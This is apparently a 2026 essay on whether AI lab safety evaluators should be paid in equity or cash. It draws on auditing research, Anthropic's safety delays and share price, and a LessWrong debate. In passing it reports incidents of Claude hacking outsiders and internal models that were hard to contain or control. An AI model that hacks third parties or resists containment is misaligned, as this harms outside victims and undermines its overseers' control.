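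Studies of real companies mostly agree on stock options, though none could assign pay at random. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, compared 153 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 153 similar ones that did not. Both short-term and long-term option grants to audit committee members were associated with more corrections. The researchers had expected this of short-term grants, but they expected long-term grants to be associated with fewer corrections, since a director who must wait for her money should care about problems that will surface later.

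Keune and Johnstone (2015), in *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, come closer to a compliance judgment because they studied errors that had already been found. When audit committee members held more stock options, managers were more likely to avoid correcting such errors if the company's results were close to analysts' forecasts. This held after Keune and Johnstone controlled for the chief executive's options. *Equity-Based Compensation and the Effectiveness of Audit Committees* links equity pay for audit committee members to lower-quality earnings figures in a sample of large and mid-sized American companies, especially where outside monitoring was weak.

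Restricted stock, which the holder must keep for some time, may affect judgment differently from options. Lynch and Williams (2012), in *Does Equity Compensation Compromise Audit Committee Independence?*, found more earnings manipulation where committee members held options and less where they held stock. Vested options accounted for the higher level and restricted stock for the lower one. A director can profit from a good quarter by exercising vested options right away, but stock she has to hold for years may lose value if that quarter's figures turn out to be false.

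The most direct contrary evidence comes from *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* (Bierstaker and colleagues, 2012), in which 56 experienced audit committee members considered a dispute between managers and an outside auditor who wanted to correct the accounts. Members whose imagined pay included long-term options were more likely to support the auditor, apparently because they thought more about fairness to shareholders. But the pay was hypothetical, and the members may well have taken more care in answering a researcher's questions than they would late in a board meeting.

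This is hard to reconcile with Archambeault and colleagues' finding on long-term grants. Companies with weak controls may happen to pay directors in options, in which case the options did not cause the corrections. Or long-term pay may make directors think like long-term owners in a thought experiment but much less at work. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that a long holding period makes stock safe for someone who judges compliance.

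### Internal auditors and company lawyers

Internal auditors resemble AI safety evaluators more than directors do, because they are employees who check their own colleagues. Eulerich, Fornwagner and colleagues ran an experiment in which internal auditors at two large conferences in Germany reported how well other participants had done on a task. Auditors tended to exaggerate the others' results when their own pay depended on the group's combined performance, and to understate them when they were competing against the others. Students behaved the same way. Equity works like the group payment, because everyone who holds it gains when the company as a whole appears to do well.

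Surveys of internal auditors are more reassuring. One used a technique that hides each person's answer, to make honesty easier. A sizeable share of the auditors admitted being reluctant to extend their checks when circumstances called for it, but neither bonuses nor stock ownership made a difference. The accounting professor Venkataraman Iyer found that auditors with profit-based pay were more willing than others to suggest a write-down, which lowers reported profit, according to FM magazine's *Internal auditors' job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds*. These auditors may have been more committed to protecting the company. Companies may also have trusted them with a bonus because they were good at the job. And surveys are poor at detecting bias that people do not know they have.

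Chen, Chung and colleagues, in *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?*, found higher external audit fees at companies that tied internal auditors' pay to company performance, particularly when they paid in stock or options instead of cash bonuses. They attribute the higher fees to outside auditors relying less on internal auditors who have a stake in the results and doing more of the work themselves. The fees suggest that outside auditors see a greater risk of bias at these companies, but they don't show that the internal auditors were biased.

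Stock pay may affect what company lawyers spend their time on. In *Executive Lawyers*, Morse, Wang and Wu found that when companies made a lawyer a senior executive, compliance breaches fell by 50% and monitoring breaches (failures to catch misconduct inside the company) by 32%. The sample covered more than 3,000 firms, according to Smith School of Business' *Are Internal Watchdogs More Like Bloodhounds or Poodles?* Lawyers whose pay rose steeply with the share price did less monitoring and prevented 25% fewer breaches. Morse, Wang and Wu did not find that stock pay weakened the lawyers' compliance work.

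Such a lawyer's contract rewards her for helping the business grow, so she has less time to look for problems, even if she never lies or misreads evidence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is also its chief science officer, and he too could end up with less time to look for problems, even if the rulings he does make are unbiased. The lawyers' record also suggests that conflicted insiders can still be useful, since companies had far fewer breaches with a lawyer among their executives than without one.

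### Disclosing the conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, which means telling people about the conflict. Disclosure costs little and doesn't require anyone to give up money. Anthropic has already disclosed its founders' holdings because securities law required it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when the estimators knew this. Disclosure seemed to make these advisers feel that they had given fair warning and so could exaggerate. They also expected the estimators to discount their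 advice, and raised their figures to compensate. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, studied both mechanisms and again found that disclosure could backfire. A client who hears about a conflict may also feel more pressure to follow advice she now trusts less, perhaps because rejecting it would look like an accusation.

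Later experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some researchers found disclosure less harmful when advisers faced feedback, penalties or professional norms. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is serious, because a client can learn to ignore a known liar, while an auditor who believes a biased figure will present it with conviction. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

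Only Anthropic's RSO gives the official answer on whether Claude is safe to release, and the public can't reject that answer as a client can reject advice. Someone who reads that he held about $20 billion of stock may trust his Risk Report less, but she can't tell whether a risk he rates as low is really moderate or high. Disclosure is more useful to a board that can give the decision to someone else. The licensing effect may be weaker at a lab than in the experiments, because an RSO's readers include critical experts and he has more to lose from an obvious exaggeration than a participant guessing at coins.

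### How far the findings apply to AI labs

Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an engineer with the right equipment could prove an auditor wrong. But to apply its automated-research threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI research would have moved without help from AI, which no instrument can measure. The Gujarat results therefore apply best to the parts of a safety assessment that an outsider can repeat, such as a capability test with a fixed scoring rule. If a lab's evaluators knew that somebody would rerun one test in five, they would probably take more care, whatever stock they owned.

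The experiments by Moore and colleagues are a better guide where the standard is vague, because they used cases on which competent people could disagree. An evaluator who wants a model to pass rarely has to falsify a result, because she can decide that a borderline score reflects an unrealistic test, and she may be right. Outright lying is probably rarer at AI labs than it was among Gujarat's auditors, but sincere bias may be more common and is much harder to prove.

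The sums are far larger at the labs. Agents in the valuation experiment were playing for a few dollars, while the evaluator could lose $300,000. None of these studies measured how bias changes across such a range. Larger sums would plausibly increase it, but very large stakes might also make people more alert to their own conflict. The option study allows a rough comparison. At accused companies without a whistleblower, employees held options over about 6% of the shares. Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options when it listed, or roughly 10% of its shares, in addition to their other stock. If options discourage reporting, Anthropic's staff have at least as strong a reason to keep quiet as the employees in that study.

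Mistakes about AI safety also take longer to discover. In Gujarat, a repeat reading could expose a false one within a couple of weeks, and false accounts are often exposed within a few years. But if a lab releases a model that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there will be no disaster 95% of the time, and the evaluator who called it safe will appear to have been right. People are poor judges of their own accuracy when their mistakes aren't exposed. In Moore and colleagues' third experiment, 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were that close. The delay is also a problem for researchers, because the studies of audit committees depended on long lists of accounts that companies later had to correct.

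Many people take safety jobs because they are worried about AI, which should make them harder to sway than most of the participants in these studies. Gujarat's auditors had little reason to care about the river, and the students estimating a company's value had no reason to be accurate beyond a $3 bonus. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity to stay free to voice his worries about AI. But such commitment protects better against deliberate bias than against unintended bias. The auditors from Arthur Andersen had seen a scandal destroy their old firm, and they still approved more of the accounts when they imagined that the company had hired them.

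## What the labs' own decisions show

Studies of auditors and company directors can only suggest how people at an AI lab would behave. In 2026, Anthropic made several safety decisions that could have cost its stockholders money. Once its shares began trading on 19 November, anyone could see how investors reacted.

### The research threshold and the August risk report

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan normally make such judgments, and each was about to own roughly $20 billion of listed stock. If they expected the news to frighten investors, they had a financial reason to wait two weeks, until after trading had begun.

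But waiting could have been expensive, because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

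The news may not have hurt the share price either, since a lab whose AI speeds up its own research may have better products to sell sooner. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which would have raised at most $64 billion. It ended up charging $83 a share, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it raised $81 billion. The statement evidently did not put investors off, though they might have paid even more without it.

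Meeting the threshold also committed Anthropic to less than it once would have. The company dropped its promise to pause in February, and the threshold now makes outside review mandatory for heavily redacted risk reports, a far smaller burden than a pause. The November statement is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will admit to crossing a threshold when doing so requires little of the company, but weak evidence of what it would do if the same admission stopped a launch.

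METR's criticism of the August report is the clearest public case of an outsider finding fault with a judgment that Amodei and Kaplan had approved. The error favored Anthropic, because a model below the threshold does not trigger the mandatory review. But an honest assessor's mistakes would also favor the company about half the time, so one such mistake is weak evidence of bias, especially when the quantity is this hard to estimate. Other outsiders cannot fully repeat METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

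The August report also disclosed much that Anthropic could have withheld. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was initially sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company was volunteering new and sometimes alarming information. He approves on the assumption that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst of it.

### The delay of Mythos

Several months before the listing, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview and delayed general access to models of its class until June 2026. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei cited the delay as an example of a safety decision that was very costly commercially. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

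Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate that cost. The company had no public share price at the time, and although its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, it might have risen faster with Mythos on general sale.

The case is also an easy test of whether stockholders will be cautious, because the damage from criminals using Mythos to break into banks would have come quickly, and investigators might well have traced it to Anthropic. A model that slightly raised the chance of a disaster five years later would be a harder test. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's safety decisions cost it a substantial amount, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them hidden from the public, forced the decision.

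### The pause of 30 November

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced two separate delays. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and this pause had already delayed some launches.

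Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It will not use any model that advances the frontier for research to improve later models until 14 days after training it. Customers could still buy the existing models, so the immediate cost was the extra revenue new ones would have brought in.

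Most of the founders' shares were locked up, so a fall in the price would have cost them little if the price recovered before they could sell. Other holders were more exposed, because some of them could sell from 15 December.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the training delay did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a disadvantage without being forced to. It is less useful for judging how they handle bad test results, because they did not present it as a response to any.

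### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). Each founder still held about 237 million shares, so the day added around $3.5 billion to each one's paper wealth. An evaluator with $3 million in stock would have gained about $476,000, more than a year's salary.

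| Date in 2026 | Share price | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offering price |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 | First day of trading |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | Sell-off in technology stocks |
| 27 November, close | About $92 | Up 11% on the day, before the essay |
| 30 November, open | $96.69 | Essay published; rumours about encryption |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | Up 15.86% on the day |
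| 3 December, high | $123.18 | A record at the time |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | Down 5.45%, after a new record of $124.17 |

Investors had other reasons to buy that Monday. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes most of the rise to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Anthropic Gains 5.9% as NVIDIA's Israel AI Factory Deal Lifts Partners*, instead credits a deal announced by the chipmaker Nvidia. That explanation is less convincing because Nvidia's own shares rose only 2.4%. Anthropic's shares had also begun to recover before the essay appeared. *Cramer Says Nvidia Gain, Anthropic Rebound Challenge AI Spending Doubts* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes Friday's 11% gain as a rebound.

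The rumours turned out to be exaggerated. On Monday evening, Anthropic published papers on possible weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. These findings do not yet threaten anybody's bank account. If the rumours alone had driven the rise, the share price should have dropped when investors learned this. But Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, found the shares "holding strong" on Tuesday morning. This is mild evidence that something else had pleased investors, possibly the pause.

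The opening price is the best guide to the first reaction, because investors had just learned of the pause. The shares opened about 5% above Friday's close (slightly less than Nolan's figure) and rose another 10% during the day. If the pause had lowered the price by 10%, other news would have had to raise it by about 17% to produce that opening. That would be a large rise for an unconfirmed rumour to cause before trading started. But a loss of 2% or 3% could easily have gone unnoticed in a stock that moves this much. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reported that on 4 December the stock was down more than 5% within 17 minutes of the opening.

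A safety delay therefore does not always visibly hurt the share price. Staff who watched this one may now expect a smaller fall after a short delay that the company chooses and explains well, which would give them less financial reason to oppose the next one. Investors could react very differently to an announcement that safeguards had failed or that a model might never be fit to sell. No comparable announcement by a listed AI developer has yet provided a clean test of this.

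### Dissent and resignations

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

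Anthropic's shares closed below $83 that day. They had fallen on the two previous trading days too, during a wider sell-off in technology stocks, so the drop is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the report.

Many staff evidently reached an alarming conclusion despite owning equity, which counts against the idea that stock blinds everyone who holds it. But an evaluator can privately believe that a model is unsafe and still write, accurately, that it meets the company's standard, if the standard is loose enough. The Axios report also does not establish whether the staff with doubts write or approve the official findings.

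Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters demanding a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human control. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

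Robinson's departure is more directly relevant to compliance, because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and knew how the company turned test results into published conclusions. But a complaint about culture is not evidence that anyone changed a particular conclusion to protect the share price.

How much a resignation reveals about the influence of money depends on what the person gave up. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers is unusually informative because he said how much equity he expected to lose. If Coxon kept any Anthropic shares, his warning would be more credible because the ban he campaigned for could reduce their value. But equity may also make dissent easier, since an employee with $10 million in vested stock can better afford to resign than a colleague who joined last year.

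People who resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, or better able to manage without the salary. Those who stay may disagree with them, think they can do more good from inside, or be waiting for their shares to vest. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who said it had struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. Five people are too few to represent a workforce of that size, but growth is a plausible reason for the change, whether or not staff own stock.

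### Commercial sacrifices and looser rules

Anthropic's defence is that it has repeatedly accepted commercial losses for the sake of safety. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to follow its mission. His reply to Calvin lists examples from the previous year, including using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. He admits that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The filters are weaker evidence than they appear, because Anthropic left them off for eleven months of contractor work.

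Calvin also objects that version 3.0 of the RSP abandoned the promise to pause. He criticises a second, weaker compliance framework that, by his account, places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. He also objects to a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, a claim Anthropic later walked back. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further, saying the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

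Amodei concedes that Anthropic could have handled the letter better, but defends both policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because rules written for last year's models may require unnecessary work on this year's and miss new dangers. But flexible rules leave more to the judgment of the people applying them, who at Anthropic own a great deal of stock.

The two accounts are compatible, because a company can hold back one dangerous model at real cost and also drop the rule that would have forced it to hold back the next. Its leaders could still choose to be cautious, but the public would depend more on their willingness to do so.

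The timing of rule changes can partly test whether financial interest drove them. If it did, Anthropic should tend to relax a standard shortly before it would otherwise have to report a failure. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after its 2024 review found late evaluations, but it reported the lapse before making the change. It revised the research threshold in April and July 2026, and declared in November that it had met the revised version. If the revisions were meant to avoid that outcome, they failed, although version 3.0 had by then greatly reduced the consequences for the company.

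### Comparing Amodei with Altman

A proper test would compare similar labs whose decision-makers differ only in how much stock they own. No such comparison exists, but the events of 30 November allow a rough one. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Both companies' leaders announced a delay that day, although Altman owned no equity in OpenAI as of February and Amodei had a very valuable stake in Anthropic.

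Both labs slowed down, which is some evidence that a chief executive's holdings do not settle such decisions. But both men were under the same public pressure, and employees with stock advised both of them. OpenAI also had less to lose by slowing down once Anthropic had done so, and Anthropic had less to lose from its delay once OpenAI joined in. Altman has other reasons to want OpenAI to succeed, so he is a poor example of a decision-maker with no interest in the result.

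The larger gap is that outsiders hear about the delays executives announce, but seldom about launches that went ahead over an evaluator's objection. Ten public delays would be impressive if the labs had overruled one objection, but much less so if they had overruled fifty, and nobody outside the labs knows which is closer to the truth. Anthropic's board and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are better placed to find out, because they receive the internal feedback along with each approved risk report. They could count how often the final report was more reassuring than the experts' draft, and check whether this happened more often shortly before a share sale.

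## Changing how safety decision-makers are paid

The simplest way to stop a safety finding from costing an evaluator money is to stop paying her in stock. Adam Scholl suggested this in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short LessWrong post from September 2024. He wrote that nearly all AI company staff receive much of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if their employers stopped building and releasing models, so roughly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm could lose a great deal of money by doing so. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest that companies could avoid "simply by compensating risk evaluators in cash instead".

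An evaluator who is paid in cash and has never owned company stock loses no money if the share price falls and has no reason to wait for a tender offer to close. She still has an interest in keeping her job and pleasing the managers who set her next raise.

One reader liked the idea partly because it looked easy to carry out, so people could learn something about companies from whether they adopted it. More than a year later, OpenAI was still offering equity to its next Head of Preparedness. That is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, since a company may offer stock to safety staff because its rivals do.

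### Whether a warning should cost the evaluator money

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Scholl with the strongest objections he knew of, without necessarily endorsing them. One is that a warning is more credible when the person who gives it could lose money as a result. If an evaluator with $3 million in stock writes a report that could cost her $300,000, her colleagues have good reason to think she means it. They might suspect an evaluator with nothing to lose of being overcautious.

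Greenblatt's other objection is that a separate pay scheme could make evaluators look like members of a rival "AI safety" tribe, and that they might come to see themselves that way. If they are instead ordinary employees on ordinary terms, the argument goes, the rest of the staff will see them as part of the same group and more readily accept a finding that hurts everyone's shares.

How much these objections matter depends on whether executives ignore honest warnings or evaluators talk themselves out of giving them. Making warnings more persuasive helps a lot in the first case but little in the second. Greenblatt favoured cash, given what he knew of the actual companies, though he thought the case for equity would be pretty good if every evaluator were an incorruptible altruist.

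One commenter in the thread replied that the signalling argument was backwards. In the commenter's view, an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then act on the estimate, preferably in ways it has set in advance. If the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much she sacrificed, the company's risk management is already broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he did not expect companies to reach that ideal soon, and he thought predefined actions were hard to get right even in good conditions. Anthropic later dropped fixed lists of safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which suggests he was right about the difficulty.

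The signalling argument also has a less obvious drawback. The following example uses invented error rates to compare an evaluator paid in cash with one paid in stock, assuming that one model in ten is dangerous.

| | Cash | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she warns if the model is dangerous | 95% | 60% |
| Chance she warns if the model is safe | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that a model she warns about is dangerous | 35% | 57% |
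| Chance that a model she clears is dangerous | 0.7% | 4.5% |

The evaluator with stock gives more believable warnings because she warns only when she is fairly sure. But she misses four in ten dangerous models, and a model she clears is about six times as likely to be dangerous as one cleared by her colleague who is paid in cash. Labs release most of the models they assess, so the public relies on all-clears far more often than on warnings.

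Different error rates could reverse the conclusion. If owning stock made evaluators drop only false alarms, the evaluator with stock would warn about 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and she would be the better judge. The argument therefore depends on whether a financial stake also suppresses true warnings. Most of the experimental evidence suggests that it suppresses some.

### What cash pay would cost

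Companies pay in stock partly to save cash, and one participant in the thread doubted that AI labs had enough cash to stop doing so. Another put the pay of a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large lab at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand such employees would cost roughly $600 million a year. A third participant replied that OpenAI could almost certainly raise that much, although it was reportedly already losing $5 billion a year.

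But Scholl proposed cash only for the people who evaluate risk. If 50 of the thousand do that work, the bill falls to $30 million.

Pay has risen a great deal since. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock per employee, paying the whole staff cash instead of stock would cost about $6 billion a year, nearly half of its revenue, which would be very hard for a company that loses money. Doing this for only 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year, a little over 1% of revenue. The true cost would be lower, because the company would keep the shares it no longer gave away and could sell them to investors.

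Some people want a much broader rule. One participant said he would feel far more comfortable if no technical, policy or strategy staff held equity that rewarded them for profits, because more people could then examine a model's dangers without that incentive distorting their judgment. He conceded that even rich labs can't just double everyone's salary.

Deciding how much cash would fairly replace the stock is harder. An evaluator who took $600,000 in cash in February 2026 instead of Anthropic stock at the tender-offer valuation would have missed at least $1.8 million in gains by November, when the company listed at more than four times that valuation. If the company promised to make up the difference, her pay would follow the share price again and the conflict would return. It could instead add a fixed premium, say 25%, when it sets her pay. Her income would then not depend on the stock,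 but nobody can know in advance what premium is fair.

Without a pay premium, staff who expect the share price to rise sharply will avoid the evaluation team. Those who join may be the company's pessimists, or researchers who could not get a better-paid job. Colleagues might discount their findings for either reason, which is close to what Greenblatt feared.

### Who would be covered

A reader asked whether Scholl meant all AI company staff or only a subset. The answer in the thread was that risk evaluators are a much smaller group, most obviously company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses).

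Paying leaders in cash instead of stock would do almost nothing to reduce their conflicts of interest unless they also disposed of the stock they already own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and Dario Amodei own far more stock than a year's pay could add. Cash pay would have the most effect on a new evaluator with no stock, who has the least power over compliance decisions.

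A company could also weaken the rule by defining the covered group narrowly. Suppose it pays its testers in cash, but a manager with $10 million in stock decides which tests they run and whether a borderline score counts as a failure. The report could still be biased even though the people who write it have no conflict. It would be safer to cover everyone who can choose the tests or reword or block a finding, and to record who did so. That group could be much larger than the evaluation team, since Anthropic's draft Risk Reports go to colleagues across the company for comment. A colleague who only comments could keep her stock, as long as people paid in cash decide whether to accept her comments.

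Special pay makes it harder to move into or out of these jobs, as one participant in the thread noted. Suppose a researcher with $1.5 million in unvested stock wants to join the evaluation team. If her stock continues to vest, she keeps the conflict of interest, possibly for several years. If the company cancels it, she loses $1.5 million by moving. Converting the stock to cash, payable on the original vesting dates, avoids both problems, although she might time her move to catch a high share price. Basing the conversion on the average price over the previous six months would make that harder.

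An evaluator who plans to return to research next year will also need the goodwill of the research managers, whose launch she may be about to delay. A waiting period before she can return would reduce that pressure, but fewer researchers would then volunteer for the job. If the company sets new stock grants in dollars, she loses nothing if the share price falls before she returns, because she will get more shares at the lower price.

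### The debate over Joe Carlsmith's equity

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He admitted that holding equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its stock fall, but accepted that some risk of distortion would remain.

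Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl wrote that someone in such a job should ideally make sure he would not lose huge sums if his own evaluation showed that further training or deployment was unsafe.

An Anthropic employee who held equity answered first. He said he had often argued inside the company for commercially costly measures and could not remember thinking about his shares while doing so. He added that if money motivated him, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes. He thought his friends, colleagues and secure, high-status job distorted his views far more than his equity did, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably had at least ten times the effect of owning stock.

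Another participant objected that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions. The experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents support this, since the agents badly underestimated their own bias. But the same experiments support the employee, because agents on a fixed fee were about as biased as agents with a share of the gains. If he is right about his surroundings, cash pay would remove only a small part of the problem, though a company can change a pay contract much more easily than it can change its employees' friendships.

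Someone else in the discussion thought that if equity could sway a man's judgment, he was the wrong man for the job. Someone replied that even honourable people rationalise when the facts are ambiguous, and that with AI it will rarely be obvious that human survival depends on a particular decision. This is a better reason for a general rule than doubts about anyone's character, because a company cannot solve the problem by hiring people of unusual integrity.

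The participants also considered the signalling argument separately for outsiders and colleagues. Outsiders struggle to judge what is in a company's interest, and many already believe that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products. One commenter argued that warnings to outsiders are best given by someone with no stake. Inside the company, an employee may be more persuasive if she can tell her colleagues that the decision will hurt her shares as much as theirs. A lab deciding whether an evaluator should own stock therefore has to choose which audience matters more. The public probably has more to gain from her independence, because it has to take much of the evidence on trust, whereas executives can see it themselves and question her about it.

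Later that month, Carlsmith replied to Scholl and agreed that the conflict was real, because equity could bias him and because what is best for a stockholder may not be best for the world. He thought refusing the equity would do much to solve the problem, although a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. But he considered the sum too large to turn down casually. He wanted the money partly to give away, and partly for his own freedom, his family and his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

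Postponing the decision leaves the conflict of interest in place. Carlsmith noted that he would have a conflict even before his stock vested, because he stood to receive the stock if he stayed.

Carlsmith also separated Scholl's proposal from a demand that people often confuse with it, that evaluators turn down stock without getting cash in its place. Scholl wanted companies to pay evaluators in cash while keeping their total pay comparable to other employees'. Without that swap, an evaluator who turns down stock takes a very large pay cut. Carlsmith noted that paying safety staff substantially less than their colleagues would make the jobs less attractive, especially to people who care somewhat about safety and also care about money. He thought that many strong researchers might fit this description, and increasingly so as the risks became more prominent. He left open whether anyone should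 press safety staff to give up equity voluntarily. Such pressure could put off the same researchers and leave a lab that relied on it with evaluators who have no financial conflict but are worse at finding dangers.

### How banks pay the people who check them

Banks have had rules on paying compliance staff for years. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, regulators concluded that bonuses for short-term profits had encouraged bankers to take dangerous risks. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) set out an international response. The principles cover traders and executives, but one concerns staff in control functions (risk, compliance and audit), who check the rest of the bank. Their pay must reflect their importance to the firm and be independent of the business areas they oversee, and staff in those areas should have no influence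 over it. The Forum also warned that if control staff are paid too little, the bank will attract weaker people and their colleagues will take them less seriously.

European law made this a binding rule. *Prudential Supervision*, the part of the EU's banking directive that deals with pay, requires banks to reward control staff for meeting the objectives of their own jobs, regardless of how the business they check performs. It also requires a board committee to directly oversee the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers. The PRA Rulebook, enforced by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, has the same two rules and also requires the pay to be high enough to attract qualified and experienced people.

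Neither rule forbids control staff from owning the bank's stock. The UK also requires covered employees to take at least half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments, and a European Union regulation treats managers of control functions as people who can materially affect a bank's risks. A compliance chief may therefore have a good deal of money invested in the bank whose rules she enforces.

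A compliance chief's shares in her employer may do little harm at a large bank. Suppose a trading desk earns 3% of the bank's profit and she makes a ruling that halves the desk's profit. If the share price falls in proportion, it drops by 1.5%, and she loses $45,000 on a $3 million holding. An AI lab earns most of its money from one family of models, so a safety chief with the same size holding could lose $300,000 by delaying the next model. To make her pay independent of the business she checks, the lab would have to make it independent of the whole company's performance.

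The bank rules also have a different purpose. The Financial Stability Board's *Compensation Practices*, a summary by the Forum's successor, describes the aim as aligning employees' incentives with the firm's long-term profitability. A bank's collapse would hurt its shareholders badly, so their long-term interest overlaps with the public's. An AI disaster could do far more damage than a lab's shareholders would have to pay for, and in that case an evaluator who cared only about long-term profit would be too lenient.

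The Financial Stability Forum doubted that firms would make these changes voluntarily, because a bank that moved first would be at a disadvantage and competition for staff would eventually force it back to the usual practice. AI labs compete for a much smaller group of specialists, so the disadvantage could be greater. An evaluator whose employer switches her pay from stock to cash can take a job with stock at a rival. If the change affects only evaluators, a lab may be able to afford to pay them enough to stay, but a rule for all leading developers would remove the disadvantage of moving first.

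### Bank-style pay rules for a lab

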